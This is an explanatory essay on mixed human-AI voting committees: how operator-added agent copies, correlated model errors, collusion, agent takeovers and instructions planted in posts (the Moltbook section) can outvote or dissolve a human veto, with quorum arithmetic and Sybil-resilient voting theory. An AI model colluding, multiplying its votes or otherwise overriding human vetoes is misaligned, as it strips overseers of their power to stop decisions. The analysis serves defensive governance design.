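# Outvoting a human veto: copies, collusion and shared models in votes among AI agents

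## When a human veto is only one vote among many

A veto is the power to stop a decision. On a committee where people and AI agents vote, a person can stop a decision only if the rules make that person's refusal final or enough other members also vote "no". Ordinary voting rules don't make any one member's refusal final, so a person who objects has one vote, the same as each AI agent.

People in the minority routinely lose votes, but they are easier to outvote when the other members are AI agents. An operator can start another agent at little cost, and a dozen agents may run on one underlying model.

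### Agents, instances and base models

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an AI agent by a loop in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, plans a step toward some task. Surrounding software carries out the step with the agent's tools and returns the result to the model, which then plans the next step. Some of the voters described below are borderline agents by this definition, because a model that reads one item and returns "correct" or "incorrect" runs no loop, but the arithmetic of voting is the same for them.

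An agent's base model is the trained model it runs on. Developers train it once, and operators can then run any number of copies. Each running copy is an instance with its own context, and Reid and colleagues treat each instance as a distinct agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Six votes on a committee of agents may therefore come from six principals with six different models, or from one principal who started the same model six times.

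### Where agents already vote

In much of the research on voting among agents, researchers give several agents the same problem, let them discuss it, and take the answer that most of them support. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) lists majority voting among the most straightforward methods. It also describes a design in which "secretaries" can switch off agents that don't align with the emerging consensus, so a dissenter can lose its place in the discussion.

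In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied only the decision rule. In their standard set-up, three agents using the same base model but playing different experts answered six sets of test questions under seven rules. Rules that required the agents to converge on one answer did 2.8% better on knowledge questions, while rules that let them choose among rival answers did 13.2% better on reasoning questions.

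With the smaller of the study's two models, requiring unanimity instead of a bare majority changed the average score by at most 2.3 points on any of the six tests, and agents under the consensus rules took 1.42 rounds on average to agree. When agents could approve as many answers as they liked, 59% of cases ended without a decision, because the agents often approved everything. Under unanimity any agent could block a decision, but they seem to have seldom done so for long.

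Panels of models also review work. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested 15 models on 82 database queries and kept the best six as judges. They then formed all 63 possible juries of one to six members and let a jury accept a query only if every member judged it correct. They chose this rule because accepting a bad query does more harm than rejecting a good one, which goes to a human reviewer. Small unanimous juries of strong models reduced false acceptances while still passing many good queries, though the results depended heavily on which models were on the jury. No person votes on these juries, and a person reviews a query only after a model has vetoed it.

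A panel can also average its judges' scores, so that one judge's low score lowers the average but cannot block the outcome. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models from three companies scored outputs that a panel of medical experts did not have the capacity to score, and the researchers took the mean.

Blockchain organisations bring agents closer to decisions that involve money. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, lets holders of its digital tokens vote on proposals, usually with more tokens giving proportionally more voting power, and software then carries out the result. In *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents and blockchains, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an average voter turnout of 6.3%, and an analysis of two large DAOs in which three to five voters could determine most outcomes. They add that no current DAO caps the voting power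 of AI agents.

Xia and colleagues regard *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) as the most systematic test so far of agents in this role. The study used a single simulated voter, built on OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, to test how an AI would have voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap, Aave and Arbitrum. The voter received each proposal along with forum discussion, the course of the voting and market data, and picked one option. Its votes didn't count towards any outcome, and the researchers compared them with the DAOs' actual decisions.

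The agent's choice matched the outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with an average of 76.6% among human voters who had voted on at least five proposals. Because the agent could see the running vote count, the researchers also tested it without the count or the discussion, and it still matched the outcome in 91.7% of cases.

These figures somewhat overstate the agent's performance. On average, 94% of the voting power backed the winning option, so most votes were not close, and on one aggregate measure of alignment the agent's lead over human voters shrinks to 0.912 against 0.908. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had 60% of the voting power or less, the agent matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time. A minority's "no" is most likely to matter in these close votes. In the lopsided ones, a voter that sides with the winners more than 90% of the time would have enlarged the majority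 and done little to protect anyone else.

Some agents may already cast votes that count. In *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO*, a thread on that organisation's forum, a participant wrote that nearly all the proposed features for voting agents were already live at Event Horizon, a project the DAO funds and has delegated treasury votes to. The claim appears to come from the project's operator. In another thread, *Event Horizon Updates*, a critic counted an average of 16 voters per proposal, noticed a jump to between 80 and 90 in the latest three, and asked whether newly added agents explained it. The question is fair, because a count of voters doesn't show how many of them are people. The critic also objected that the original idea had been to bring in people with something to say, not to have agents vote for disinterested users.

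### A committee of four people and six agents

A hypothetical committee of four people and six AI agents decides whether a company releases a new version of its software. Each member has one vote. All six agents vote "yes" and all four people vote "no".

Whether the people stop the release depends on the quota, the number of "yes" votes a proposal needs. A simple majority means more than half, a supermajority means a higher share, often two thirds, and unanimity means everyone. A blocking minority is a group with just enough "no" votes to defeat a proposal. If *b* of *n* members vote "no", at most *n* − *b* can vote "yes", so the proposal fails if *n* − *b* is smaller than the quota *q*. A blocking minority therefore has *n* − *q* + 1 members.

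| Rule | "Yes" votes needed out of ten | Votes needed to block | Result when the four people vote "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 | 5 | Release passes, 6 to 4 |
| At least two thirds | 7 | 4 | Release fails |
| Unanimity | 10 | 1 | Release fails; one "no" would have been enough |
| Reserved veto for the people | Irrelevant once they veto | The veto alone | Release fails whatever the count |

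Under a simple majority, the people are one vote short of blocking the release. If one agent joined them, the vote would be tied at five, and a tie is not a majority. Under the two-thirds rule they block the release, but if one person switches sides, it passes 7 to 3. If one person abstains, the result depends on whether the rule counts all members or only votes cast, because six votes are less than two thirds of the ten members but exactly two thirds of the nine votes cast.

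Percentage thresholds can also be misleading in small groups. Kaesberg and colleagues define a majority as more than 50% and a supermajority as more than 66%, but with three voters both require two votes.

Unanimity lets each person block a decision alone, but it gives every agent the same power, so any one of the six agents could stop a release that all four people want. A reserved veto gives a named party the right to stop a decision whatever the vote count. It is the only rule in the table that treats the people differently from the software, though designing such a right is a separate problem.

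A quorum is the minimum number or share of voters who must take part for a vote to count. It is separate from the quota, and DAOs commonly set both. With a quorum of six, the agents on the release committee can hold a valid vote while every person is away. If the quorum is seven, at least one person must take part, so under simple majority the people can stop the release by all staying away, even though they would lose if they turned up and voted "no".

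Engineers sometimes say "quorum" when they mean a quota. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "quorum" for a rule that requires agreement from at least *k* of *n* agents, and lists as an advantage that up to *n* − *k* agents can "fail or disagree without blocking". With ten voters and a quota of six, *n* − *k* is four, so all four people on the committee could object and the proposal would still pass if the other six voters agreed. The rule appeals to engineers because a few crashed agents cannot hold up the rest, but it also gives a considered human objection the same effect as a crash.

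### Copies, shared judgment and coordination

So far the committee has had a fixed membership and agents who happen to agree. There are three ways agents can come to outvote people who would otherwise have blocked a decision or found an ally among the agents.

An operator can add copies of an agent to the committee. If each copy gets a vote, four "no" votes that used to be enough to block a proposal may no longer be enough, even if no existing member changes its vote. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party gains influence by appearing under many identities.

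Correlated judgments can cause people to be outvoted without any change in membership, even if the agents don't communicate or know of one another. Agents that run on the same base model may misread a test result in the same way, leaving the people without the one dissenting agent they needed under simple majority. Using models from different companies does not fully solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), panels of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes.

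Coordination requires the agents' votes to respond to one another. One form is collusion, in which agents steer their votes toward a shared end, either by agreeing on it openly or by converging as they watch what the others do. Another is conformity, in which an agent changes its vote because it sees how the others vote, even without a shared aim. *L-MAD* (2026), a test of debating agents on legal questions, reports that smaller models tended to adopt the dominant line of reasoning under rules that force consensus, even when that reasoning was flawed. Larger models generally did better under the same rules.

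The routes often overlap, since copies of one agent also share its base model, but they call for different remedies. Reid and colleagues recommend a mix of models where agents might share errors, and blind voting where they might anchor on each other's answers. Blind voting would not help if six agents made the same mistake independently, and neither measure limits how many votes one operator controls.

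### Stopping a decision and replacing it

A veto only stops. If the people veto the release, the status quo continues, meaning whatever remains in force when a proposal fails, and the old version stays in use. An override substitutes another decision, such as an order to release a different version. (Legislatures also speak of overriding a veto, by which they mean a vote that sets the veto aside.)

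The distinction matters most when the status quo is dangerous. Suppose the company has already released the new version and the people now want to withdraw it. Withdrawal is a new proposal, so it needs "yes" votes. The people have four, which is too few under any of the three quotas in the table, and the higher the quota, the fewer agents it takes to keep the software running. A reserved veto doesn't help, because there is no decision for them to block. The people would need either the agents' votes or a power to override them.

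When agents vote on answers, there may be no status quo to fall back on. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a framework that uses the first agent's solution if voting produces no decision within the permitted number of rounds. A minority that blocks agreement until the rounds run out therefore hands the decision to whichever agent spoke first. A person who joined such a vote would be wrong to expect a "no" to mean "do nothing".

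### Theory, experiments and incidents

The committee arithmetic is theoretical and applies to any kind of voter. The findings on shared errors and conformity come from laboratory tests among models.

None of the settings described above includes a deployed case in which agents outvoted a formal human veto. The debates that Kaesberg and colleagues ran and the juries of Ullah and Serwadda had no human voters. Capponi and colleagues' agent voted only in simulation, and the Arbitrum threads are about delegated votes rather than vetoes. Committees that mix humans and agents may still be uncommon. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely design their agents to coordinate with one another. They also observed that organisations discover incidents internally and systematically fail to share them, so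 the lack of a published case is weak evidence that none has occurred.

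## How extra copies change majorities, quorums and blocking minorities

The four people on the release committee can lose their power to block if someone adds enough agents that vote "yes", even if no existing member changes their vote. This is easier to do if the committee can't tell two agents from one agent under two names.

### Douceur's argument about identities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that computers on a large network can't reliably tell by themselves whether several names belong to several machines or to one. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which many machines store files or run computations for one another. These systems often give the same job to several machines so that one faulty machine does little harm. That protection fails if one machine takes the job under several names.

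Douceur distinguishes an entity, the party that acts, from an identity, the name it presents to others. His model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives and no one can break the encryption. Even so, a machine gets information about the others only through their messages. To check whether two identities belong to different entities, it can rely on an agency that certifies them, test them itself, or accept new identities when ones it has already accepted vouch for them.

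A test has to demand something one entity couldn't do alone, such as solving several hard puzzles at once. An entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can therefore pass as ρ entities. The tests also have to run simultaneously. Otherwise, a single entity can reuse its resources to pass one test after another under any number of names.

Requiring a newcomer to have *q* vouchers leaves similar gaps. If *q* dishonest entities work together, they can vouch for any number of invented ones. Even one weak entity can get in several times if the honest participants run their tests at different times. With 100 honest participants and ten vouchers required, it can pass the tests of ten groups of ten, one after another, and gain a new accepted identity from each group.

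Douceur concludes that without a central authority to match identities to entities, a Sybil attack is always possible unless all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large distributed system. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers on the subject and found that about half either recommended certification, as Douceur had, or described the problem without solving it.

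A committee of ten is far smaller than a large distributed system, and the company presumably keeps a list of its members. Whoever keeps that list can act as the central authority. Douceur's argument applies fully to open votes, where anyone may register an agent. It also applies to a committee whose list-keeper records names without checking who is behind them.

### Why another agent is cheap

An operator can gain an extra agent by starting another instance from the same specification, whereas a person who wants an extra human vote has to recruit someone, who may refuse, change sides later or tell others about the arrangement. Reid and colleagues add that agents' identities are transient, so deterrents such as dismissal or liability don't apply to them.

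Tests of computing power would do little to stop this. Operators can rent computing power, so ρ is roughly whatever an operator can pay for. A committee that admitted every agent able to pass such a test would in effect distribute votes according to operators' budgets. The people could start their own agents to vote "no", but the result would then depend on who could afford more agents.

Douceur also calculates that if a system can tolerate a fraction φ of false identities, and each dishonest participant can present *g* identities, the system can tolerate only a fraction φ/*g* of dishonest participants. A rule that withstands one third of identities being false would therefore withstand one ninth of participants being dishonest if each appeared three times. The formula somewhat understates what a committee can tolerate, because invented members also enlarge the total. If one of seven members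 is dishonest and appears three times, that member holds three of nine votes, or one third, so the true limit in this example is one in seven.

### Adding "yes" votes

Suppose two of the six agents on the release committee side with the people, so the release fails by 4 votes to 6. If an operator adds three copies of an agent that votes "yes", the release passes by 7 to 6. Under a simple majority, the operator needs one more copy than the number of votes its side is behind by.

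Copies are even more effective where the rules set the quota as a fixed number of votes. Suppose all six agents again vote "yes" and all four people vote "no", and the committee's rules require seven votes because seven was the smallest number that was at least two thirds of ten. Adding one copy of an agent brings the "yes" vote to 7 of 11, or 64%. That is short of two thirds, but the release passes unless someone has updated the rule.

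### Dissolving a blocking minority

A quota that grows with the committee is harder to reach than a fixed one, but adding copies can still reach it. Suppose a release needs the votes of at least two thirds of all members. Four people can block six agents, because 6 of 10 is too few. With one added copy, 7 of 11 is still too few, but with two, 8 of 12 is exactly two thirds and the release passes. The four people still vote "no", but a blocking minority in a committee of 12 needs five members.

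More generally, let *h* people vote "no" and *a* agents vote "yes", and let *t* be the share of "yes" votes required. With *s* copies added, the proposal passes when

(*a* + *s*) / (*h* + *a* + *s*) ≥ *t*, which is the same as *a* + *s* ≥ *h* × *t* / (1 − *t*).

At a threshold of two thirds, *t* / (1 − *t*) equals 2, so the agents need twice as many votes as the people. At nine tenths, they need nine times as many.

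| Share or number of "yes" votes required | Copies needed to defeat four "no" votes | Count afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Seven votes, whatever the size of the committee | 1 | 7 of 11 |
| At least two thirds | 2 | 8 of 12 |
| More than two thirds | 3 | 9 of 13 |
| At least three quarters | 6 | 12 of 16 |
| At least nine tenths | 30 | 36 of 40 |
| Unanimity | No number is enough | |

A higher threshold makes the attack more expensive, but 30 more agents may not cost much. A committee that allows unlimited registration therefore gains little security by moving from two thirds to three quarters. Under a unanimity rule, no number of copies can override a single "no", but every agent, copied or not, also gets a veto.

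Copies can also block a decision. Suppose the release is already out, and the four people and three of the agents vote to withdraw it. They have 7 of 10 votes, which meets the two-thirds threshold. If an operator adds one copy that votes "no", the votes for withdrawal are 7 of 11, which is below two-thirds, and the software stays in use. A higher threshold makes blocking easier, so theorems about fake voters have to cover both the decisions the fakes can pass and the ones they can block.

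### Filling a quorum

With a fixed quorum of seven, the people can stop a vote by staying away only if there are six or fewer agents. Adding one copy to six agents lets them meet the quorum on their own and approve the release unanimously. If the threshold counts only votes cast, staying away then leaves the people worse off than attending, because it removes their four "no" votes from the count.

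A proportional quorum takes more copies to meet. If 70% of members must take part, the number required rises as the committee grows. With three copies, 9 of 13 members are present, one short of the quorum of ten. A fourth copy brings attendance to 10 of 14, and the quorum is still ten, so the vote is valid. The formula for blocking minorities gives the same answer with the quorum's share in place of *t*, because an absence counts against a proportional quorum just as a "no" counts against a threshold based on all members.

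Proportional quorums also have a weakness: agents that never take part can prevent a valid vote. If someone registers five such agents, the committee has 15 members and needs 11 of them, so it cannot hold a valid vote even if all ten original members turn up. Idle registrations have no effect on a fixed quorum of seven. Unless a committee can keep both voting and silent copies off the list, it has to choose between the two quorums according to which kind of copy worries it more.

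### When an extra instance is an illegitimate vote

Operators run several instances for many reasons, most of them unrelated to voting. For a committee, the useful test is whether one party has more votes than the rules were meant to give it. To apply this test, the committee has to decide what to count.

In a DAO where voting power is proportional to tokens held, a holder who spreads 100 tokens over ten agents still has 100 tokens' worth of votes. But if the DAO also had a quorum based on the number of voters, the holder would count as ten voters toward it instead of one. The release committee example assumes that the rules intend one vote for each principal.

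Reid and colleagues observe that commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Suppose one committee agent starts three workers to check different parts of the release. Its principal still has one vote if the workers report back and only the original agent votes, but has four if the voting software gives every running instance a vote. It would be unfair to call this an attack, since nobody intended one, but the three extra votes are still illegitimate and affect the people's blocking minority just as votes from deliberate copies would.

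That case results from a mistake about delegation. Reid and colleagues advise that an agent's sub-agents should generally receive only a subset of its permissions. A vote needs a stricter rule than a permission such as reading a file, because several workers can read the same file without harm. The original agent could let one worker vote in its place, but it shouldn't pass the vote to all three.

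If an agent restarts under a new name and the committee removes the old name from its list, the agent still has one vote. A restart adds a vote only if both names count in the same ballot, either because the agent votes before and after the restart or because the old registration stays active. Douceur makes the same point about tests that run one after another, since a single agent can use two names without ever running twice at once. If the old name stays on the list but never votes again, it still raises a quorum set as a proportion of the list.

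Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may break an agreement and return under a new identity, leaving its bad record behind. This would deceive members who relied on that record, but the vote count would still be correct because the agent would have only one vote.

An operator might run two instances with different instructions, telling one to look for security flaws and the other to consider the drawbacks of delay. The two may well vote differently, and a committee that wants both perspectives can openly give the operator two seats. Under a rule of one vote per principal, however, the second vote is illegitimate even when the instances disagree, because the operator wrote both sets of instructions and can rewrite either before a close vote.

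Under the same rule, two principals who independently choose the same base model are each entitled to a vote. Their agents may make the same mistakes, which can make the decision worse, but neither principal has taken anyone else's vote. It is less clear how many votes two departments of one company should have if each runs its own agent. The rules would have to state whether the principal is the department or the company.

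**Separate agents taken over by one party.** An outsider who gains control of several agents casts votes that belong to other people, even though the agents and their principals are genuine and the list of members is accurate. Douceur defines a Sybil attack as the forging of multiple identities, which wouldn't cover this case because nobody has forged anything. Reid and colleagues do include it, because one party acts through many identities. The votes are illegitimate under either definition.

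Reversing a majority can take fewer agents if an attacker takes over existing ones instead of adding copies. When two agents side with the people and the release is failing by 4 to 6, an attacker who takes over those two agents reverses the result to 6 to 4, whereas an operator adding copies needs three. But takeovers alone can't break the people's block under the two-thirds rule, because even an attacker who controls all six agents has only 6 of 10 votes. If all four people vote against the release, the attacker has to add seats to pass it. A limit on registration would therefore preserve the people's block in that case, even though it wouldn't prevent the takeovers.

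### What the Moltbook figures show

The number of agents that can vote may be much larger than the number of people who own them. Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment and vote on posts. *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a misconfigured database that exposed the platform's records. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, and the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

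According to Wiz, the platform had no limit on how fast anyone could register agents and no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script. Reid and colleagues repeat the figures as "some evidence of identity fabrication", and say that researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals. The true number could be lower, because the database recorded accounts and one person may have had several, or higher, because some registrations may have had no recorded owner.

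*Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the platform, said he had directed his own agent to register a million users. The article doesn't make clear whether the headcount of 1.5 million agents included them. If it did, one researcher's test accounted for two thirds of the agents, and the rest averaged about 29 per owner. Either way, an average doesn't show how many owners ran a single agent and how many ran thousands.

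The figures are still good evidence that the number of registrations is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. If Moltbook had held a vote with a fixed quorum of 1,000 agents, 12 owners with the average 88 agents each could have met it. Nagli's test is stronger evidence for Douceur's argument, because it shows how many identities one person could create where nobody limited registration.

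They show much less about voting. Owning many agents isn't in itself an attack, and many registered agents may never have voted on anything. Wiz doesn't report that any owner's agents voted as a bloc. It did find that anyone with the exposed credentials could have taken over any account. It also found that outsiders could change content on the platform without logging in, so it questioned the integrity of the posts and votes from the period of exposure. These findings show only that someone could have rigged votes. Reid and colleagues also cite a count of 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions in posts that other agents would read, and they mention upvoting a chosen post as one possible aim of such instructions. The count doesn't show how many votes changed.

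Votes on Moltbook also expressed approval of posts rather than deciding proposals. They had no quota or quorum, and no group of people was trying to block a decision.

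## What a voting rule can guarantee when some voters are fake

A committee that can't keep fake voters off its list can still choose a voting rule that limits the harm they do. How much a rule can limit that harm depends on the share of fake voters and on how many genuine voters don't vote.

### Genuine voters, fake voters and the status quo

*Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) argues that the status quo should be an option in every vote. A vote on a single proposal already includes it, because a "no" leaves things as they are. But an organiser who offers only a closed list of changes has in effect vetoed the status quo. If a town votes on where to move its hospital, the ballot should include leaving it in place. A committee can also fall back on the status quo when it can't trust the count.

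Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, use this idea to study votes with fake participants. Their model assumes that some genuine voters abstain and that every fake voter votes, which is the worst case. The voting rule uses only the ballots cast, which don't show who is genuine. Let *s* be the share (not the number of copies) of everyone on the list who are fake, and *m* the share who are genuine but abstain.

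A rule is safe if it passes a proposal only when more than half of all genuine voters, including those who abstained, want it, so keeping the status quo is always safe. A rule is live if the genuine voters who take part can pass any proposal by all voting for it, even when every fake voter votes "no". Meir and colleagues call these properties 0-safety and 1-liveness, and also define weaker versions of each.

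### Virtual votes and the bound

The proposed rule adds virtual votes for the status quo and then takes a simple majority. If 90 people vote and the rule adds 36 virtual votes, a proposal needs more than half of 126. That means more than 63 votes, or more than 70% of those cast. With two options, adding virtual votes is therefore the same as requiring a supermajority, and the threshold still has to be chosen.

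Suppose a proposal passes with more than a share *k* of everyone on the list. In the worst case all the fake voters support it, so its genuine supporters make up more than *k* − *s*. For safety that has to be more than half of the genuine voters, so *k* must be at least (1 + *s*)/2. For liveness, the genuine voters who take part, 1 − *s* − *m*, must exceed *k*. Some *k* satisfies both conditions only if (1 + *s*)/2 is less than 1 − *s* − *m*, which simplifies to

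3*s* + 2*m* < 1.

If everyone votes, fake voters must make up less than a third of the list, a limit that Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon had already found in 2019. If no voters are fake, fewer than half can abstain.

### An example with 100 voters

If a list of 100 voters includes 20 fake voters and 10 genuine voters who abstain, then 3*s* + 2*m* is 0.8, so a safe and live rule exists. Genuine voters cast 70 of the 90 votes.

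| Share of the 90 votes required | "Yes" votes needed | Genuine supporters if all fakes vote "yes" | Safe | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 46 | 26 of 80 | No | Yes |
| At least two thirds | 60 | 40 of 80 | No | Yes |
| More than two thirds | 61 | 41 of 80 | Yes | Yes |
| More than 70% | 64 | 44 of 80 | Yes | Yes |
| At least three quarters | 68 | 48 of 80 | Yes | Yes |
| At least four fifths | 72 | 52 of 80 | Yes | No |

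Requiring more than 70% of the votes cast gives both properties, as does any quota from 61 to 70 votes. Requiring at least two thirds falls one vote short, because a measure could then pass with 40 genuine supporters out of 80, which is a tie rather than a majority.

The weaker grades of safety measure how far a rule falls short of full safety. Under simple majority, a proposal could pass with 26 genuine supporters, although 15 more of the 80 genuine voters would have to change their minds to give it a genuine majority. In the notation of Meir and colleagues, the rule is only 15/80-safe, or about 0.19-safe.

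Even when a supermajority rule is live, a few genuine voters may be able to block a proposal that most of them want. If the 20 fake voters all oppose a proposal, 64 of the 70 participating genuine voters must support it for it to exceed 70%, so seven genuine opponents can block something the other 63 want. Liveness guarantees only that genuine voters can act when all of those who take part agree, so a faction that controls fake voters may still gain a great deal of blocking power.

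The committee also has to know roughly how many fake voters it has. Meir and colleagues suggest sampling voters to estimate *s*, whereas an organiser can usually work out *m* from the list of eligible voters. Overestimating either number keeps the rule safe but makes change harder. If registration is open, an estimate may soon be out of date. With the same 80 genuine voters and 10 abstentions, ten more copies would raise the number of fake voters to 30 out of 110 and 3*s* + 2*m* to exactly 1.

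### Why a cleverer rule would not help

At that point, no rule that works only from the ballots can be both safe and live. Meir and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that produce the same ballots but require different results.

Suppose 20 of 100 voters are fake and 20 genuine voters abstain, so that 3*s* + 2*m* equals 1. The votes could come about in either of these ways:

| | Fakes oppose the proposal | Fakes support the proposal |
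|---|---|---|
| Genuine "yes" votes | 60 | 40 |
| Genuine "no" votes | 0 | 20 |
| Fake "yes" votes | 0 | 20 |
| Fake "no" votes | 20 | 0 |
| Genuine abstainers, all preferring the status quo | 20 | 20 |
| Count | 60 to 20 | 60 to 20 |

The count is 60 to 20 whether the fake voters oppose the proposal or support it, so the rule must give the same result in both cases. If the fakes oppose it, every genuine voter who took part supports it, and a live rule has to pass it. If the fakes support it, only 40 of the 80 genuine voters support it, and a safe rule has to reject it. The rule therefore cannot be both live and safe. With more fake voters or more abstentions, the genuine supporters in the second case become a minority, which makes the conflict worse.

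Meir and colleagues give this example and one other, with 10% fake voters and 35% abstaining, as cases where a rule can have both properties. Both lie exactly on the boundary, where 3*s* + 2*m* equals 1, which their theorem excludes. The error is small, since a list with 19% fake voters and 20% abstaining would qualify, but a committee that copied either example would be one vote short.

With three or more options, adding virtual votes for the status quo and then choosing the option with the most votes can fail with just over 20% fake voters, even if everyone takes part. Keeping the status quo unless one option wins a supermajority restores the earlier bound, but the status quo may then win without receiving any votes.

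### If abstention is random

The proof assumes the worst about people who stay away, namely that they all prefer the status quo. If abstention is random, the absent voters hold much the same views as those who vote, and the condition relaxes to

3*s* + *m* < 1.

Since 1 − *m* is the share of the list that votes, this means fake voters must cast less than a third of the votes. The committee can cancel them out by adding just one virtual vote for each fake voter. With 20 fake voters and 20 random abstentions, a proposal would need more than 50 of the 80 votes cast. Any proposal that passed would then have the support of at least 31 of the 60 genuine voters who took part, and presumably of a majority of the absent ones too.

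Meir and colleagues prove the exact result only for very large populations. For finite ones, they show that the chance of a seriously unsafe outcome falls exponentially as more genuine voters take part, so the result offers little assurance to a committee of ten.

The two conditions give very different answers when turnout is low. At the 6.3% average that Xia and colleagues cite for DAOs, about 94% of voters abstain, so under the stricter condition no rule is safe and live even without any fakes. Under random abstention, a rule could withstand fake voters making up about 2% of the list. (This is a rough comparison, because DAOs usually count tokens and not voters.)

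Abstention is unlikely to be random on a committee that mixes people and agents. An agent can vote every time, while people get ill, go on holiday or lose interest. If people are also more likely than agents to object, the missing votes will be mostly "no" votes. The stricter bound therefore seems the better one to use.

### What the bound means for a human minority

Safety protects the majority among genuine voters. If each of the six agents on the release committee belongs to a different principal, all six are genuine, and a perfectly safe rule can still let them outvote the four people.

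The committee could instead count only the people as genuine and treat every agent as potentially fake. The bound then allows only one agent on a committee with four people. With two agents, a proposal would need five of the six votes to guarantee that most of the people wanted it, so the four people couldn't pass anything on their own. With six agents, the same guarantee would take nine of the ten votes. Nothing could pass without the votes of three people, but all four people together would need five agents' votes to change anything. One person's objection still wouldn't be enough to stop a decision.

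These theorems don't cover a veto reserved for a named person, because such a veto depends on who casts a vote and not just on the count.

### Rules under which copies gain nothing

The safety and liveness results limit how many fake voters a rule can withstand. Economists have also looked for rules under which extra votes bring no advantage, however many there are. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) call a rule false-name-proof if no voter can get a better result by casting the same vote again under other names. A stronger version of the definition also covers extra votes that differ from the voter's first one.

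Bonifacio and Fioravanti report a result by Fioravanti and Massó (2024) about votes on a list of items, such as the changes to include in a software release. It makes these assumptions:

- Preferences are separable, meaning that adding an item improves a package exactly when the voter likes that item on its own.
- Nobody can gain by voting against their true preferences.
- Every combination of items is a possible outcome.

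Under these assumptions, a false-name-proof rule must adopt each item either whenever at least one voter wants it or only when all voters do. This rules out simple majorities, two-thirds majorities and every other quota in between.

The reason is easiest to see with a single proposal and a rule that only counts votes. Suppose one voter votes "yes" and another votes "no". If the proposal fails, the "yes" voter must not be able to rescue it by adding copies, so a single "no" has to defeat any number of "yes" votes, which is unanimity. If the proposal passes, the "no" voter must not be able to defeat it by adding copies, so a single "yes" has to be enough against any number of "no" votes, which is a quota of one.

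Unanimity lets any agent block a proposal, so an operator with a thousand agents has no more blocking power than an operator with one. But an outsider who manages to register a single agent also gets a veto. False-name-proofness protects against voters who multiply a vote they already have, but not against someone who shouldn't have a vote at all. A single fake voter can destroy liveness under unanimity by blocking every proposal, just as a single fake "yes" can destroy safety under a quota of one by passing a proposal that no legitimate voter supports.

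A quota of one is useful when keeping the status quo is dangerous, such as when released software turns out to be unsafe. A committee could require unanimity to release a version but only one vote to withdraw it, so that any member could stop the software before or after release. An agent would gain nothing in either vote by adding copies of itself, but one badly behaved agent could shut down software that everyone else wanted.

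Other assumptions leave even fewer possible rules. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if voters also never do better by abstaining, a false-name-proof rule has to ignore who casts each vote. It also can't treat all the options alike when voters may rank them in any order, so some option must have an advantage, as the status quo does under unanimity. Conitzer (2008), whose result they describe, allowed rules that use chance and found that a rule that treats the options alike must either pick one at random, or pick two at random and choose the one all the voters prefer, otherwise tossing a coin.

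Unanimity and a quota of one also have a weakness when preferences aren't separable, meaning that voters care about combinations of items. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, counts how many other ballots a voter must know before a false vote might help and can't hurt. If each item needs *q* of *n* votes to pass, that number is the smaller of *q* and *n* − *q* + 1, which is the size of a blocking minority. With ten voters, it is five under simple majority, four under the two-thirds rule, and only one under unanimity or a quota of one.

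Suppose a member wants a release only if it comes with extra monitoring, and the committee votes on the two separately, requiring unanimity for each. A single vote against monitoring defeats it, so a member who learns of one can vote against the release without risk, despite wanting the two together. Agents that can read one another's ballots could do this more easily than people usually can, which is a reason to keep ballots secret until everyone has voted.

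### The one-third bound in distributed computing

Computer scientists reached a limit of one third much earlier, while studying how machines can agree when some are faulty. A machine with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to different machines. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) credits Lamport and colleagues (1982) with showing that it takes 3*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* such faults. Ten machines can therefore tolerate three faulty ones among them.

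He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, work through the conditions for agents that vote on whether a computer system should carry out an action. Let *N* be the number of agents, *f* the number with Byzantine faults, *u* the number of other agents that fail to provide a usable vote, and *q* the quota. Two groups of *q* agents must share at least 2*q* − *N* members. If that overlap is larger than *f*, it includes at least one agent that follows the rules and wouldn't have approved two conflicting actions. So *q* has to be greater than (*N* + *f*)/2. For a good action to pass even if the faulty agents withhold their votes, *q* can be no more than *N* − *f* − *u*. Together these conditions require

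*N* > 3*f* + 2*u*.

Dividing by *N* gives an inequality of the same form as 3*s* + 2*m* < 1, with faulty agents in place of fake voters and unusable votes in place of abstentions. The lower limits on the quota match too.

The two results still protect against different things. In the Byzantine problem, there may be no single trusted count, and parts of the system could commit to conflicting decisions. It may not matter which decision the working machines reach, as long as they all reach the same one. In a committee vote, everyone can see one count, but the genuine voters disagree, and fakes could tip the result against the genuine majority. The Byzantine bound also assumes a fixed list of machines. If one party can keep adding names, as Douceur's argument suggests it can, *f* grows with every new name.

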